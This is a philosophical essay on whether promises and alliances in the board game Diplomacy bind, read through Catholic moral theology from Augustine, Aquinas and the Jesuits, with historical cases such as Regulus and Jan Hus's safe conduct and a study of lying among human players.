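Later theologians argued about whether compulsion prevents a contract from forming or only lets the victim escape it. Decock reports that Molina and another Jesuit, Fernão Rebelo, thought the slightest coercion made a contract void from the start. The common view, which Lessius shared, was that the contract stands until the victim has it annulled. Theologians also asked how much fear was enough to invalidate a contract, often by considering what would frighten a reasonable person. They also discussed people who abuse their right to sue.

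Whether Germany's threat releases France from its promise depends on why coercion matters. Grisez objects to coercion because it limits a person's options and so excludes free self-giving. Taken strictly, this would void nearly every peace agreement in Diplomacy, since each side agrees partly to avoid an attack. Aquinas objects because the coercer has done wrong. If Germany has promised France nothing, it may attack, and it is hard to see how announcing the attack first makes it wrong. France has then made a poor bargain but must keep it. If Germany had instead threatened to tell the French player's employer something embarrassing, France would owe it nothing. Aquinas's reason seems to fit the game better, and it is compatible with the Catholic teaching that a promise freely made to an enemy binds.

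Fraud can also free someone from a promise. Grisez says that wronging people can't give you a claim on them. If Italy invents a Russian plot to get Austria to promise an attack on Warsaw, Austria may drop the promise when it finds out. Lessius required the deception to have caused the agreement, so the lie doesn't free Austria if it would have agreed anyway. He also held that only the deceived party can cancel the agreement. One reason was that dishonest gamblers were tricking people into wagers and then, if they lost, arguing that their own fraud had made the wager void.

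Suppose England and France agree to stay out of the Channel, but France never intends to keep its word. England can cancel the agreement when it discovers this. France can't, and still owes England what it promised, so France may be the only one with a duty left. But if England moves into the Channel out of greed before it discovers anything, it has broken faith rather than cancelled the agreement, even though France was deceiving it.

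### When the ally breaks the agreement first

Grisez says that a promise loses its force if its expressed conditions aren't met, and that two-sided promises often have such conditions. If France agrees to keep out of the Channel provided that England does, France is no longer bound once an English fleet enters the Channel. Players don't always say "provided that", but in an exchange each side plainly gives its promise for the other's. Lessius thought that someone who makes a binding offer in an exchange tacitly requires the other party to bind himself in return. He was explaining how agreements begin, but if the other party's promise is essential at the start, it would be strange if his keeping it made no difference.

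One player's breach releases the other only from the same bargain. If England keeps out of the Channel but fails to support France into Belgium, France may have lost only its reason to return that favor. An accidental failure doesn't count as a breach. If an English fleet is still in the Channel because England wrote a faulty order, France might reasonably ask before retaliating.

The hardest case is the preemptive stab. Because orders are secret, a player who waits for proof of betrayal gets it too late. Italy sees that Austria has moved an army next to Venice, expects a stab and stabs first. Suspicion alone can't release Italy from its promise, or each ally's fear of the other would release them both and no agreement would last. If Russia shows Italy a note in Austria's handwriting arranging the attack, Italy has a much better case. It can treat Austria's promise as fraudulent, or the condition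 of its own promise as already broken. When the evidence falls between suspicion and such a note, Italy can often protect itself without breaking its word by leaving an army in Venice.

### When the board changes

A player looking for an excuse will probably say that the situation has changed. In *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas accepts this excuse if circumstances have changed "with regard to persons and the business in hand". He cites the Roman philosopher Seneca, who held that a promise binds only while everything remains the same. Aquinas seems to mean only changes that affect something the promise depended on, since he speaks of a man who promises with "due circumstances being taken for granted". If any change were enough, every Diplomacy alliance would end within a turn.

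The Jesuits turned this into a theory of tacit conditions. A promise is a private law that a person makes for himself, and a lawmaker doesn't intend his law to cover every case. According to the Portuguese Jesuit Manuel de Sá, an obligation doesn't cover anything the promiser would have excluded if he had thought of it. Meagher similarly says that a promise stops binding if one can reasonably assume the promiser wouldn't have made it had he foreseen the change.

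This seems to excuse a player who wants to stab. Suppose Italy promises not to attack Trieste, and Austria then sends its armies east and leaves the city empty. Italy can say, perhaps honestly, that it would never have promised if it had known Trieste would be empty. Players usually stab when an attack would gain them more than they expected, so nearly all of them could say the same.

But the theologians limited the excuse of changed circumstances. Lessius asked what prudent people would take the promiser to have excluded, so Italy can't judge its own case. The Jesuits generally excused only ignorance that the promiser could not have overcome. They gave no relief to the buyers in the old case of a merchant who sells grain at a high price in famine-stricken Rhodes, knowing that more ships are on the way. Decock reports that Lessius wouldn't apply the rule about changed circumstances to these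 buyers, even though they would have refused the price if they had known about the ships. Catholic Answers says of vows that someone who knows he is ignorant of something relevant, and goes ahead anyway, has bound himself. Every Diplomacy player is in a similar position, because he knows that he can't predict the board two years ahead.

So if both allies foresaw that one of them would someday have a good chance to attack, it seems the chance can't excuse him when it comes. But in another of Lessius's examples, the fact that an event was foreseeable helps the person who wants to get out of the promise. A man lends something for a fixed period and then urgently needs it back. Lessius lets him reclaim it early, and says the borrower should have realized from the start that this might happen. If the borrower wanted protection, he could have bargained for a clause that ruled it out. Italy could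 likewise argue that Austria knew the risks of leaving Trieste empty and never asked for a guarantee.

I think the difference lies in what the lender is pleading.

The lender's claim rests on urgent need. A lender who had merely found someone willing to pay rent for the thing would have no such claim, and Italy likewise has only an opportunity. Grisez similarly holds that a promise loses its force if unforeseen conditions make it unfairly burdensome to keep, and passing up a free supply center is hardly an unfair burden. Moreover, Trieste is empty largely because Austria believed Italy. A promise not to attack would give Austria very little assurance if it lapsed as soon as Austria relied on it.

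A player may really need to break a promise. Suppose Austria has promised Germany to stay out of Bohemia, and Russia drives the Austrian army out of Vienna. If Bohemia is the only open province next to Vienna, the army must retreat there or disband. Austria is then in a position like the lender's. Germany should probably accept the retreat, but Austria ought to leave as soon as it can.

A closer case is an ally who is about to win. France has 17 centers, and England can stop it from taking an eighteenth only by breaking their agreement and attacking Brest. Both players knew from the start that this might happen. But if England keeps the agreement, it loses the game, and few players would expect that of an ally. By Grisez's test of fairness, England has a reasonable excuse, much better than Italy's.

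Decock quotes the Jesuit Juan de Lugo (1583–1660) warning that if exchanges carried tacit conditions about changed circumstances, people could doubt the validity of any contract and lawsuits would be endless. Lugo released a party from an agreement for fraud or for a mistake about its substance. An alliance is an exchange, so by his standard a changed board would not end one, and Austria would need Germany's permission even for its army in Bohemia.

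Allies who don't want to promise that much can promise less. Aquinas lets a promiser bind himself for a certain time or under a certain condition, so Italy could have offered peace until the end of 1903, or for as long as Turkey remained a threat. Italy and Austria might also both understand, without saying so, that the alliance will last only while it suits them. Italy then breaks no promise by taking Trieste, but only if Austria really understood the alliance that way. A player who thinks his neighbor may attack whenever it's advantageous doesn't usually leave a home center empty.

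Someone who sincerely believes that a promise has lapsed still has obligations. Lessius required a party who relied on a tacit condition to compensate the other. Grisez says that a conscientious promiser presumes the promise holds until he is morally certain that it has lapsed. He adds that the people concerned sometimes agree on what is fair once they have all the facts. Italy could do something similar by telling Austria, before anyone writes orders, that it no longer considers Trieste off limits. Italy would lose the advantage of surprise, which it has only because Austria still believes the promise.

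## Why promises to enemies must be kept

Catholic writers rejected the idea that a promise to an enemy counts for less, or for nothing, even in the much harsher setting of real war, and they took a good part of their case from a pagan. A Diplomacy player could use the same idea to excuse a betrayal, because only one power can win outright and every ally is therefore also an opponent. Italy could also excuse taking Trieste, for example, on the ground that Austria was never a friend.

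### Regulus and the pirates

The pagan was Cicero, the Roman statesman who shares his name with Meta's program. In book 3 of *On Duties*, which Project Gutenberg offers in Latin and English, he defends Marcus Atilius Regulus, a Roman general captured by the Carthaginians in the third century BC. They sent him to Rome under an oath to return unless the Senate gave back certain noble prisoners. Regulus refused to vote, because he didn't consider himself a senator while his oath to the enemy held. But he advised the Senate to keep the prisoners, because they were young and good officers and he was already old. The Senate agreed, and Regulus went back to Carthage, where his captors killed him by keeping him awake.

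Cicero fairly presents the arguments that Regulus didn't have to keep his oath. Some say that the gods don't get angry, so Regulus had nothing to fear from them, and that perjury was a lesser evil than torture. Others say that the Carthaginians had extorted the oath by force, or that something so greatly to a man's advantage might turn out to be right. Cicero answers that an oath binds because of justice and good faith, whatever the gods feel, and that no evil is greater than moral wrong. He also holds that being useful doesn't make an act right, and that a wrong act is never really useful. His reply about force is the weakest, since he mostly says that nobody can force a brave man.

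The objection that Diplomacy players would recognize comes from a tragedy by the Roman poet Accius. King Atreus, asked whether he has broken faith, answers that he has never given any to the faithless. Cicero thinks the line suits a wicked king, but he suspects that anyone who adopts it as a principle wants "a mere loophole for perjury". A player who says that everyone lies in this game, so he owes them nothing, is repeating Atreus. His excuse rests on his low opinion of the other players, whereas an ally's actual breach of their agreement might release him.

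Cicero makes an exception for pirates, to whom he thinks nobody owes anything. A man who promises them a ransom for his life and doesn't pay has deceived no one, even if he swore to pay, because a pirate is "the common foe of all the world" and not a lawful enemy. Carthage was a lawful enemy because Rome had declared war on it and shared laws with it, including those of the fetials, the priests who oversaw treaties and declarations of war. Cicero adds that breaking an oath is perjury only if the man who swore it understood that he must keep it, and he quotes a character in Euripides who says that his tongue swore but his mind did not. A Catholic would have trouble accepting this as a general rule, because Aquinas says that someone who swears deceptively is bound by the other person's sound understanding of the oath.

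Cicero also rejected tricks for evading promises made to an enemy in a lawful war. After the battle of Cannae, Hannibal sent ten Roman captives to the Senate, under oath to come back if they failed to arrange an exchange of prisoners. According to Polybius, nine returned. The tenth had gone back to the camp soon after leaving it, pretending that he had forgotten something, and he argued that this return had satisfied his oath. The Senate sent him to Hannibal in chains. Cicero says that deceit only makes perjury worse. In Diplomacy, England would be playing the same trick if it promised France to take its fleet out of the English Channel in the spring, did so, and sailed back in the fall, knowing that France had bargained for the Channel to stay empty.

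### Ambrose, Joshua and Augustine

Ambrose, the fourth-century bishop of Milan, wrote a book on duties for his clergy and borrowed freely from Cicero's. In the chapter *Justice should be observed even in war and with enemies*, he argues that justice applies everywhere, always and to everyone, so it must apply to enemies. If two armies have agreed on the day or place of a battle, it is unjust for one of them to occupy the ground early or attack ahead of time, even though both still mean to fight. Germany and Russia could make a similar agreement in Diplomacy by promising to leave Sweden alone until 1903, though each expects a war after that.

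Ambrose accepts harsher vengeance on treacherous enemies. His example is Moses, who left none of the Midianites alive because they had led many Israelites into sin. But Ambrose treats treachery as a reason for severity once the enemy has lost, and he never suggests that it would have excused Moses from keeping a promise to the Midianites.

Joshua's treaty with the Gibeonites is a more direct test of this, because the enemy got the promise by fraud. Ambrose tells the story in a later chapter (*Nicene and Post-Nicene Fathers, Ser. II, Vol. X*). The Gibeonites lived nearby and feared an attack, so they put on torn shoes and worn-out clothes, claimed to come from a distant country and asked for an alliance. Joshua believed them and made peace. The Israelites were angry when they found out, but Joshua thought the peace had to stand because it was confirmed by oath, and that attacking the Gibeonites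 to punish their treachery would break his own pledge. He made them do the lowest kind of work instead.

Holding Joshua to his oath is stricter than what the later theologians taught about fraud. Lessius let a deceived party cancel an agreement that the deception had caused, and Joshua would hardly have made an alliance with the Gibeonites if he had known they lived nearby. The oath probably accounts for the difference. Aquinas held that a forced oath should be honored because of the duty to God, and that reason would also apply to an oath won by fraud. A Diplomacy player who made peace because of a lie has sworn nothing to God, so he may cancel the agreement. But Joshua dealt with the Gibeonites openly, whereas a player in his position will be tempted to say nothing and let the liar go on trusting him until orders are submitted.

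Augustine gave the rule its best-known form in *Letter 189*, which he wrote in 418 to Boniface, a Christian army commander who wanted spiritual advice. He tells Boniface that bodily strength is God's gift, which a soldier mustn't use against God. A pledge, he explains, "is to be kept even with the enemy", and still more with the friend for whom one is fighting. He then says that people wage war to obtain peace, so Boniface should have the spirit of a peacemaker even in battle.

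Augustine doesn't explain how the two thoughts connect, but a likely connection is that wars usually end when enemies accept each other's word. A commander who breaks a truce may win the next battle, but he makes every later offer of peace less believable, including honest ones. If the duty rested only on this, it would seem to fail where nobody would ever discover the breach or the enemy could never negotiate again. Augustine's first reason, that the soldier would be using God's gift against God, doesn't depend on these consequences.

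### Aquinas on ambushes

If a soldier must keep faith with his enemy, it isn't obvious that he may ambush him. Aquinas addresses this problem in *Whether it is lawful to lay ambushes in war*, which is available online from the Christian Classics Ethereal Library (CCEL). One objector cites Augustine's letter to Boniface and argues that ambushes offend against faithfulness just as lies do. Another appeals to the Golden Rule, reasoning that our enemy is our neighbor and that, since nobody wants to be ambushed, nobody should lay an ambush.

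Aquinas thinks ambushes are lawful in a just war, and he argues for it in five steps:

1. A commander lays an ambush in order to deceive the enemy.
2. There are two ways in which one person's words or actions can deceive another.
3. He may tell the other person something false or break a promise to him. This is always unlawful, because, as Ambrose wrote, there are rights of war and covenants that even enemies must observe.
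4. Or he may deceive the other person merely by not declaring what he intends. Nobody has to declare this all the time. Christians keep back parts of their own teaching from people who would mock it, so a commander has all the more reason to hide his plan of campaign.
5. An ambush only hides a plan, so an army may use one.

Aquinas begins by saying that the purpose of an ambush is to deceive, and ends by saying that ambushes can't properly be called deceptions. The two remarks are consistent if he means that the enemy forms a false belief on his own. The enemy sees an empty road and concludes that it is safe, though nobody has told him so. If the commander had promised him safe passage along that road, the enemy would have the same false belief because he trusted the commander's word.

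Aquinas answers the Golden Rule objection by saying that a man would have a disordered will if he were unwilling for others to hide anything from him. We should treat others as we could reasonably want them to treat us, and nobody can reasonably want his opponents to tell him everything, so hiding a plan wrongs no one. But a man can reasonably want people to keep their promises to him. Before any promise, the enemy has no claim to know where the army will march. A truce gives him a claim that the army won't march on him, and he may send his own troops home because of it.

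Samek Lodovici (2022), in *L'etica della guerra (e l'amore ai nemici) in Tommaso d'Aquino*, points out that Aquinas discusses war in his treatment of charity, not of justice. Aquinas never argues that an enemy isn't a neighbor. A Christian must want eternal life for his enemies, as he does for himself, and include them in his general prayers, though he needn't want them to win. Samek Lodovici also stresses that for Aquinas some acts are wrong in themselves, and good consequences can make them less bad but not right. Aquinas calls deceiving an enemy by a falsehood or a broken promise "always unlawful", so a general couldn't justify breaking a truce by showing that it would shorten the war.

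Aquinas is discussing a just war, in which the other side is in the wrong, but he doesn't raise the objection that wrongdoers shouldn't profit from a promise made to them. He could reply that the truce gave them a right to be left alone, which they didn't have before. A creditor has a right to his money even if he is a bad man. The promiser could also have refused to offer a truce if he thought the enemy deserved no respite.

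The line between hiding and lying is less clear in practice than in the article. Aquinas defends ambushes by citing God's command to Joshua to lay one at the city of Ai. In the biblical story, part of Joshua's army also pretends to flee to draw the defenders out. A nod can be a lie, and perhaps this retreat is not one because a nod answers somebody's question and everyone knows what it means, while a retreating army isn't addressing anyone. The enemy draws a conclusion from the retreat at his own risk. If the two sides had agreed that a retreat would count as surrender, the same movement would be a false statement.

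Ambrose also gives an awkward example. When Syrian soldiers come to seize the prophet Elisha, he prays for God to blind them and then says that he will bring them to the man they are looking for. He leads them into a city where they are at the mercy of the king of Israel, and they learn only there that their guide was Elisha. He persuades the king to feed them and let them go. Ambrose concludes that faith and justice apply in war, but does not comment on Elisha's choice of words. Elisha's statement was true, and by Aquinas's test he told no lie and broke no promise, though the Syrians would surely have said that he tricked them.

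### Robbers and unbelievers

Cicero and Aquinas agree that a pirate or robber has no claim to a ransom he extorted, but for different reasons. Cicero bases this on the pirate's status, and Aquinas on the coercion. If the victim swore to pay, Cicero still allows him to keep his money, while Aquinas holds that he should honor the oath.

Aquinas and Cicero also seem to differ when no force is involved. Suppose a robber lends honestly acquired money to a neighbor. Aquinas's reason for cancelling the ransom doesn't apply, so the neighbor owes the money. Cicero says flatly that there should be no pledged word with a pirate, which appears to let the neighbor keep it. Aquinas's position is easier to defend because it gives nobody an excuse to avoid a debt by calling the creditor an outlaw. Even by Cicero's standard, the other players in a Diplomacy game aren't pirates. They have all accepted the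 same rules, and a player who repeatedly betrays allies is still following them, though one who sneaks a look at other players' orders might be closer to a pirate.

Medieval rulers faced this question in practice when they made promises to people of another religion. A safe conduct was a ruler's guarantee that someone could travel unharmed, and both Christian and Muslim rulers had reason to want theirs respected. Scott, in *To Go, Stay, Tarry, and Return*, describes several from the Spanish kingdom of Aragon. After taking a town from its Muslim defenders, King Peter III confirmed an agreement allowing any of them to cross the sea to Muslim lands with all their belongings. In 1276 he guaranteed the safety of two Muslims accused of murder while they came to testify, stayed and went home, but he gave them no immunity from the charge. Scott doesn't show that all these guarantees worked, but she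 argues that rulers wouldn't have kept issuing them if nobody had trusted them.

### Heretics and their creditors

Catholic lawyers found promises to heretics a harder problem than promises to Muslims, partly because of the double meaning of the Latin word *fides*. *Trust Beyond Faith* (Decock, 2016) explains that it can mean religious faith or fidelity to promises, so it was tempting to ask whether someone who had abandoned the faith was still owed fidelity. Church law already gave some support for answering no. In the eleventh century, Pope Gregory VII released subjects from their oaths to excommunicated lords and forbade them to stay loyal. A later law made heretics' goods subject to automatic confiscation, although secular rulers could not seize them until a church judge had passed sentence.

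Ordinary debts raised the same issue. The thirteenth-century canon lawyer Hostiensis thought that a contract with an excommunicated person was valid only in favor of the other party, because otherwise excommunication would have no force as a penalty. Panormitanus, a fifteenth-century abbot and law professor, disagreed. He held that the excommunicated creditor was still owed the money but couldn't enforce his rights until the Church lifted the sentence. In the meantime, the debtor should leave the money in a sacred place rather than endanger his soul by dealing with the creditor.

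After the Reformation, the stricter rules became hard to follow because markets across Europe were full of merchants who considered one another heretics. The Spanish bishop Diego de Covarrubias firmly opposed Panormitanus, and the Jesuit Francisco Suárez later argued against Panormitanus's reading of the law. Decock credits Covarrubias and Lessius with opening the way to a private law that worked across religious divisions, years before the Dutch Protestant Hugo Grotius attempted something similar.

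The fullest Jesuit treatment came from Martin Becanus, whose book on keeping faith with heretics appeared in 1608. *Martinus Becanus, on the duty to keep faith with heretics* (Decock, 2019) contains the first English translation. Becanus opposed religious liberty in principle, but he held that Catholics must keep their promises to people of other confessions. According to the Acton Institute, which published the translation, he drew on the contract law of the Spanish theologians to argue this. His view is useful here because it did not depend on thinking that heretics were harmless or their errors unimportant.

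### The safe conduct of Jan Hus

By the time Becanus wrote, Protestants had been accusing Catholics for generations of believing that they did not have to keep faith with heretics. Their best evidence was the death of Jan Hus. Hus, a Prague preacher who defended the English theologian John Wyclif, agreed in 1414 to appear before the Council of Constance to answer charges of heresy. After months of negotiation, Sigismund, king of the Romans and later emperor, gave him a safe conduct. In it he instructed secular princes and princes of the Church to allow Hus and his companions "freely to go, stop, tarry, and return", in the translation Scott uses.

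Hus arrived in early November and was imprisoned before the month ended. He was held until July 6, 1415, when the council condemned him and handed him over to Sigismund to be burned. CCEL's *Huss at Constance*, an older Protestant history, concludes that a king did not keep his word. Hus thought so too, writing from prison that "Christ deceives no man by a safe-conduct." Sigismund protested at first but gave way when Cardinal Pierre d'Ailly and others argued that a minor matter like Hus shouldn't delay the reform of the Church, which is very nearly the argument from advantage that Cicero had rejected.

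The council became harder to defend in September 1415, when it responded to complaints about the broken promise by declaring that a safe conduct given to a heretic isn't binding, and that no one should keep a pledge that harms the Catholic faith or the Church's jurisdiction. The summary of papal registers on British History Online shows that a papal bull of February 1418 confirmed the declaration about safe conducts. That makes the declaration hard for a Catholic to dismiss as the work of an irregular assembly, even though Catholic Online's *Council of Constance* calls the council only partly ecumenical.

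Catholic replies usually separate the arrest from the execution. A Catholic account in the forum thread *In confession of absolute ignorance*, which relies on the church historian von Funk, acknowledges that Bohemians always regarded the arrest as a breach of faith by Sigismund, but treats the execution differently. According to Scott, who disputes them, several modern historians support this distinction by arguing that the safe conduct protected Hus on imperial territory but not from a church court. Their argument fits the ordinary rule that nobody can bind himself by promising what he has no right to give, since a king has no right to give away a church court's jurisdiction.

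Hus's own conduct gives that reply some support. Before he set out, he wrote to the king and queen of Bohemia that he was willing to suffer the penalty for heresy if the council condemned him. If he and Sigismund both understood the safe conduct that way, it promised him a safe journey and a hearing, but not that he would survive a guilty verdict. Scott thinks it did guarantee his return to Bohemia, though she doesn't claim that it gave him immunity. She thinks he would probably have returned as a condemned man awaiting execution.

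Scott answers the Catholic reply by pointing out that Constance was an imperial city and that the council needed Sigismund to carry out the execution. She also notes that rulers knew how to exclude heretics when they wanted to. In 1365 Peter IV of Aragon gave a prisoner protection that would lapse if the prisoner became a heretic. Sigismund put no such exception in Hus's safe conduct, even though a charge of heresy was the reason for the journey. One historian has suggested that rulers gave heretics safe conducts to lure them to trial. Scott answers that this couldn't have worked often, because people would have stopped trusting safe conducts.

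The arrest is still very hard to defend, because the council hadn't convicted Hus of anything and he had come voluntarily to be heard. The argument about jurisdiction is also weaker here than it looks, because Sigismund wasn't the only one who reassured Hus. According to the CCEL history, Pope John XXIII, whom the council later deposed, promised that nobody would do Hus violence, even if Hus had killed the pope's own brother. A pope can't claim he had no authority over a church court. Perhaps he meant only unlawful violence, but Hus's friends could reasonably have taken him to promise more.

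The council's declaration doesn't contradict Augustine if it is read narrowly, as a ruling that secular princes can't block a church court, although a prince who gives a guarantee he can't honor still owes the other person a warning. If it is read broadly, as a rule that a pledge to a heretic doesn't bind because he is a heretic, it contradicts what Augustine told Boniface and what Aquinas wrote on ambushes. Becanus's book is evidence that Catholics themselves came to reject that rule. Martin Luther, who traveled to the Diet of Worms under a safe conduct in 1521, said that one must keep a safe conduct even if it was promised to the devil.

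Augustine's concern about peace turned out to be justified. When Hus's followers agreed to negotiate with the Council of Basel in 1432, they wanted carefully drafted safe conducts from the council, two cities and Sigismund, among others. Two princes also agreed to have troops escort them there and back.

### Opponents in a game

If a general must keep his word to an army that is trying to kill his men, a Diplomacy player can't break his word just because a rival is trying to win, since rivalry over supply centers is much milder than war. But Diplomacy players all know in advance that the rules don't make their agreements binding, and Ambrose's generals had no such rule. Any exemption for players therefore has to come from the terms of the game, and it would cover agreements between the closest allies as much as those between enemies.

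Leaving that exemption aside, we can apply Aquinas's distinction to a single turn. In the fall of 1902, Germany has fleets in Denmark and the Baltic Sea, and Russia has a fleet in Sweden and an army in Finland. Germany plans to attack Sweden from Denmark with support from the Baltic. If the Russian army supports the fleet, the attack fails because each side has a strength of two. But Russia would rather send the army into Norway, which is empty.

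Suppose first that Germany and Russia have no agreement. Germany spends the negotiating period talking to Russia about Turkey and never mentions Sweden. Russia decides that the German fleets are probably there to watch England, moves its army to Norway and loses Sweden. Germany has laid an ambush, but Russia could see both fleets, and nobody had told it that they were harmless.

Now suppose that in the spring Germany and Russia promised to leave each other alone in the Baltic for the rest of the year. The orders and the result are the same, but Russia sent its army away because Germany had given its word, and might well have kept it in Finland otherwise. Germany has deceived Russia in the way that Aquinas says is always unlawful, even if it made the promise sincerely and never told a lie.

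A direct question makes silence more difficult. If there is no truce and Russia asks whether Germany will attack Sweden, Germany can't falsely say no. It can say that it doesn't discuss its orders, though Russia may take this as a yes and keep the army in Finland. Germany will do better if it gives that answer every turn, even when it has nothing to hide. It might also say, truthfully, that it has been worrying about England all year. This is Elisha's method, and Aquinas's article gives no clear reason to forbid it, but if Germany does this habitually, Russia will become more wary of what it says.

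Players would probably call the attack a stab if the two powers had been working together against Turkey, whether or not they had ever discussed the Baltic. Aquinas would ask what they had promised. An alliance against Turkey doesn't always include a promise about Sweden. But if Russia could attack Turkey only by leaving its north exposed, and Germany urged it to attack, Germany would have trouble denying that it had promised to stay out. If the truce had run only until the end of the spring turn, Germany could have attacked in the fall without notice, because both sides knew the date and Russia had no promise left to rely on when it moved its army.

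## Whether promises made inside a game bind

If a Diplomacy player may break a promise that a real general would have to keep, it must be because of something all seven players accepted before the first turn. The obvious candidate is the rule that nothing said in negotiations is binding. A player who has betrayed an ally can use this rule to argue either that the alliance was never a promise, or that it was a promise but his ally had already given up the right to hold him to it.

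### The argument that nobody promised anything

Players tend to say there was no promise. Black, in *Thaddeus Speaks*, an article for a Diplomacy newsgroup, argues that people who sit down to play implicitly agree not to trust one another, and that words in the game don't carry their ordinary meaning. He compares stabbing an ally to a fake in American football. When a fullback runs into the line without the ball, the defender has no reason to feel insulted, because it was his job to see through the fake.

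A football fake isn't a promise, so Black still needs a reason to think that "I'll support you into Belgium" isn't one either. Grisez's account of promising, in *What Are One's Responsibilities with Respect to Promises and Secrets?*, supplies it:

1. Nobody can make a binding promise while implying that he has no responsibility to keep it.
2. Before the game begins, every player accepts that nothing said in negotiations binds.
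3. A player who then says "I'll stay out of the Channel" implies, to people who know the rule, that he has no responsibility to do so.
4. So the player has made no binding promise, and he breaks none by sailing into the Channel.

The argument is weakest in its claim about what the player implies. Grisez's own example is someone who makes a promise while saying that it would be wrong to keep it, and so withdraws it immediately. A Diplomacy player who says "I promise" withdraws nothing, and the disclaimer is in a rulebook he may not have read in years. A defender of the argument can answer that a convention doesn't need repeating, since an actor who proposes marriage on stage doesn't need to remind anyone that he is acting. But a Diplomacy player says "I promise" to get his ally to move an army, while nobody in the theater makes plans based on what the actor says.

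Even without a promise, England might owe France a warning before sailing into the Channel, because it led France to hope the Channel would stay empty. But a stab depends on surprise, so a duty to warn would remove stabbing from the game, and players who chose a game that includes stabbing can hardly call a stab unfair. France was also equally free to disappoint England.

### Giving up the claim in advance

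The other defense admits that the player promised:

1. A promise no longer binds once the person who received it has given up the claim to have it kept.
2. Each player, by sitting down to a game in which agreements don't bind, gives up all such claims against the others before any alliance exists.
3. So a player who stabs an ally takes nothing to which the ally was still entitled.

People can give up a claim in advance, as a boxer does when he consents to punches before they are thrown. But it is hard to know whether the players have released one another from their promises, because a release has to be clear, and sitting down to play is not a very clear way to give one.

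Herzog (2017), in *The Game You Are in*, raises a similar difficulty about job interviews and business negotiations. People who enter an activity with its own rules may consent to treatment that would otherwise wrong them. But the consent must be informed, voluntary and rational, and it is easier to presume when both sides have an equal say in what they are doing. Seven experienced Diplomacy players probably meet this standard about as well as anyone could.

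The two defenses lead to different results when someone objects to the custom. Suppose the player running Italy announces before the first turn that he will hold people to their word. If players may break their word only because their allies have released them, he has refused that release, and anyone who makes him a promise is bound to keep it. If table talk never amounts to a promise, his announcement alone doesn't change that, although a player who answers "Fine, you have my word" has probably made a real one.

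A player can also give up his freedom to break agreements. The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes two games that junior officers played as character training, which is part of army chaplains' work. In 2017 the officer playing Russia said at the start that he meant to be honest and keep his integrity throughout. He did, and built a strong relationship with Turkey, though the game was never finished. The other officers could reasonably have held him to agreements that they were free to break themselves.

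### The case for saying that alliances bind

Someone who thinks alliances do bind can begin with the wording of the rule. White's *How to Lie Diplomatically*, an article from the magazine *Diplomacy World*, quotes an older version: "The rules do not bind a player to anything he says." Read literally, this means only that the rules of Diplomacy don't oblige a player to keep his word, and he might still be obliged in conscience to keep it.

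The grammar probably can't support that conclusion. White himself takes the sentence as permission to lie at every opportunity, and questions only whether doing so is smart. Munro (2006), in *Applying the Way of the Owl*, quotes the fourth edition, where it is the discussions and agreements that don't bind, and draws much the same permission from it. Under either wording, a publisher can't repeal a natural-law duty, but it can offer players a convention about what their words will mean, which takes effect if they accept it. So how players use the words matters more than how the rulebook phrases the rule.

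They use them to make other people rely on them, and this gives a better argument for binding:

1. A player who says "You have my word" wants his ally to leave a border undefended because of it.
2. The ally will do so only if he takes the words as a commitment.
3. Someone who deliberately gets another person to take his words as a commitment has to honor them in that sense, whatever he privately meant.
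4. So the player is bound.

Aquinas's discussion of crafty oaths and Lessius's discussion of pretended promises give good support to the principle about private meanings. The claim that an ally relies only on commitments is less certain. He may treat "You have my word" as evidence of what the other player will probably do, much as he treats the position of that player's fleets. Similarly, a poker player who makes a large bet wants opponents to act on it but does not promise them anything.

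But a large bet is evidence because the player risks money on it, while a player who makes a promise that binds nobody risks nothing. White's explanation is that reputation can make a player's word evidence even if no player feels any obligation. He recalls about five games in which nobody would talk to him and players attacked him on the first move, before he could stab them. In a later game he kept every agreement with Russia for three years, even when Russia didn't, and then broke all of them in a single move. The Russian player said that he wasn't angry and would have done the same.

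Munro also thinks that most of the game is about trust, and that an early reputation for lying seldom leads to much success. Both men are advising players on how to do well. An alliance needs players who are reliable for the time being, and self-interest can be enough to make them reliable. The need for trust therefore doesn't prove that players have a duty to keep their promises, though it does count against Black's description of seven people who have agreed not to trust one another.

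### How often players lie, and how often others believe them

Peskov, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *It Takes Two to Lie*, measured how far players trust one another. They ran 12 online games in which a program carried all the messages. Senders had to mark each message as truthful or as a lie before the program would deliver it, and recipients then marked whether they believed it. The researchers told players that a lie typically means saying what one knows to be false in an attempt to deceive, and asked them to mark any message that mixed truth and lies as a lie. Players earned at least $40 for finishing a game, with bonuses of $24 for winning and $10 for the most successful lies.

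The players exchanged 17,289 messages and marked fewer than 5% of them as lies. In nine of the games, senders marked 591 lies among 13,132 messages. Recipients suspected almost as many, 566, but not necessarily the same ones. In the two games that the researchers set aside for testing lie-detection software, recipients believed 165 of the 207 lies, or four in five. (The paper also gives 88.3% as the share of lies that humans spot, which doesn't fit these counts and is probably their accuracy over all messages.)

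Players believed lies even when they had reason to be careful. In one exchange, Italy told Germany that it had a reputation in the hobby for sincerity, and marked the message as a lie. Germany believed the message but attacked Italy anyway. In another game, an Italy with a long record of deception lied separately to each of the other survivors about accepting a five-way draw, and they all believed it.

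The average participant had played more than fifty games, so they knew the rule, yet they evidently still believed one another. That doesn't show they thought they had a claim on the speaker. They could have believed a message simply because about nineteen in twenty were honest.

The figures also measure lies, not broken promises. A player who sincerely offered Austria peace and attacked a year later would have marked the offer as truthful, so the study doesn't show how many agreements the players kept. Having to label every message may have made some of them more honest than usual, although the bonus for successful lies gave them a reason to lie.

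On balance, the claim that nobody has promised seems right about an ordinary alliance between players who know the custom. They rely on each other's words but have accepted the risk. "I promise" is then an emphatic report of what the speaker now intends, which is a lie if the speaker does not intend it.

### Why the other player cannot excuse a lie

Players often assume that the consent that excuses a stab also excuses the lies leading up to it. Alexander (2010), in *Diplomacy as a Game Theory Laboratory*, mentions an acquaintance with a strong aversion to lying who wanted him to add a qualification. She considers that anyone who plays Diplomacy without first securing an agreement outside the game has waived the right to complete honesty from her. The same reasoning might work for promises. For lies, the strict view of Augustine and Aquinas rules it out:

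1. People can give up only what others owe to them.
2. A promiser owes performance to the person who received the promise, so that person can give it up.
3. A lie may injure the hearer, but it is also wrong in itself, because words are signs of what a speaker has in mind and the liar uses them to signify something else.
4. The hearer can overlook the injury but has no authority over the misuse of speech.
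5. So a hearer can release a speaker from a promise but can't make a lie lawful.

Aquinas states the premise about misuse in *Lying*, when he answers someone who would lie to prevent a killing. He says that because lying is disordered in itself, we may not lie to rescue a neighbor from danger, just as we ordinarily may not steal to give alms.

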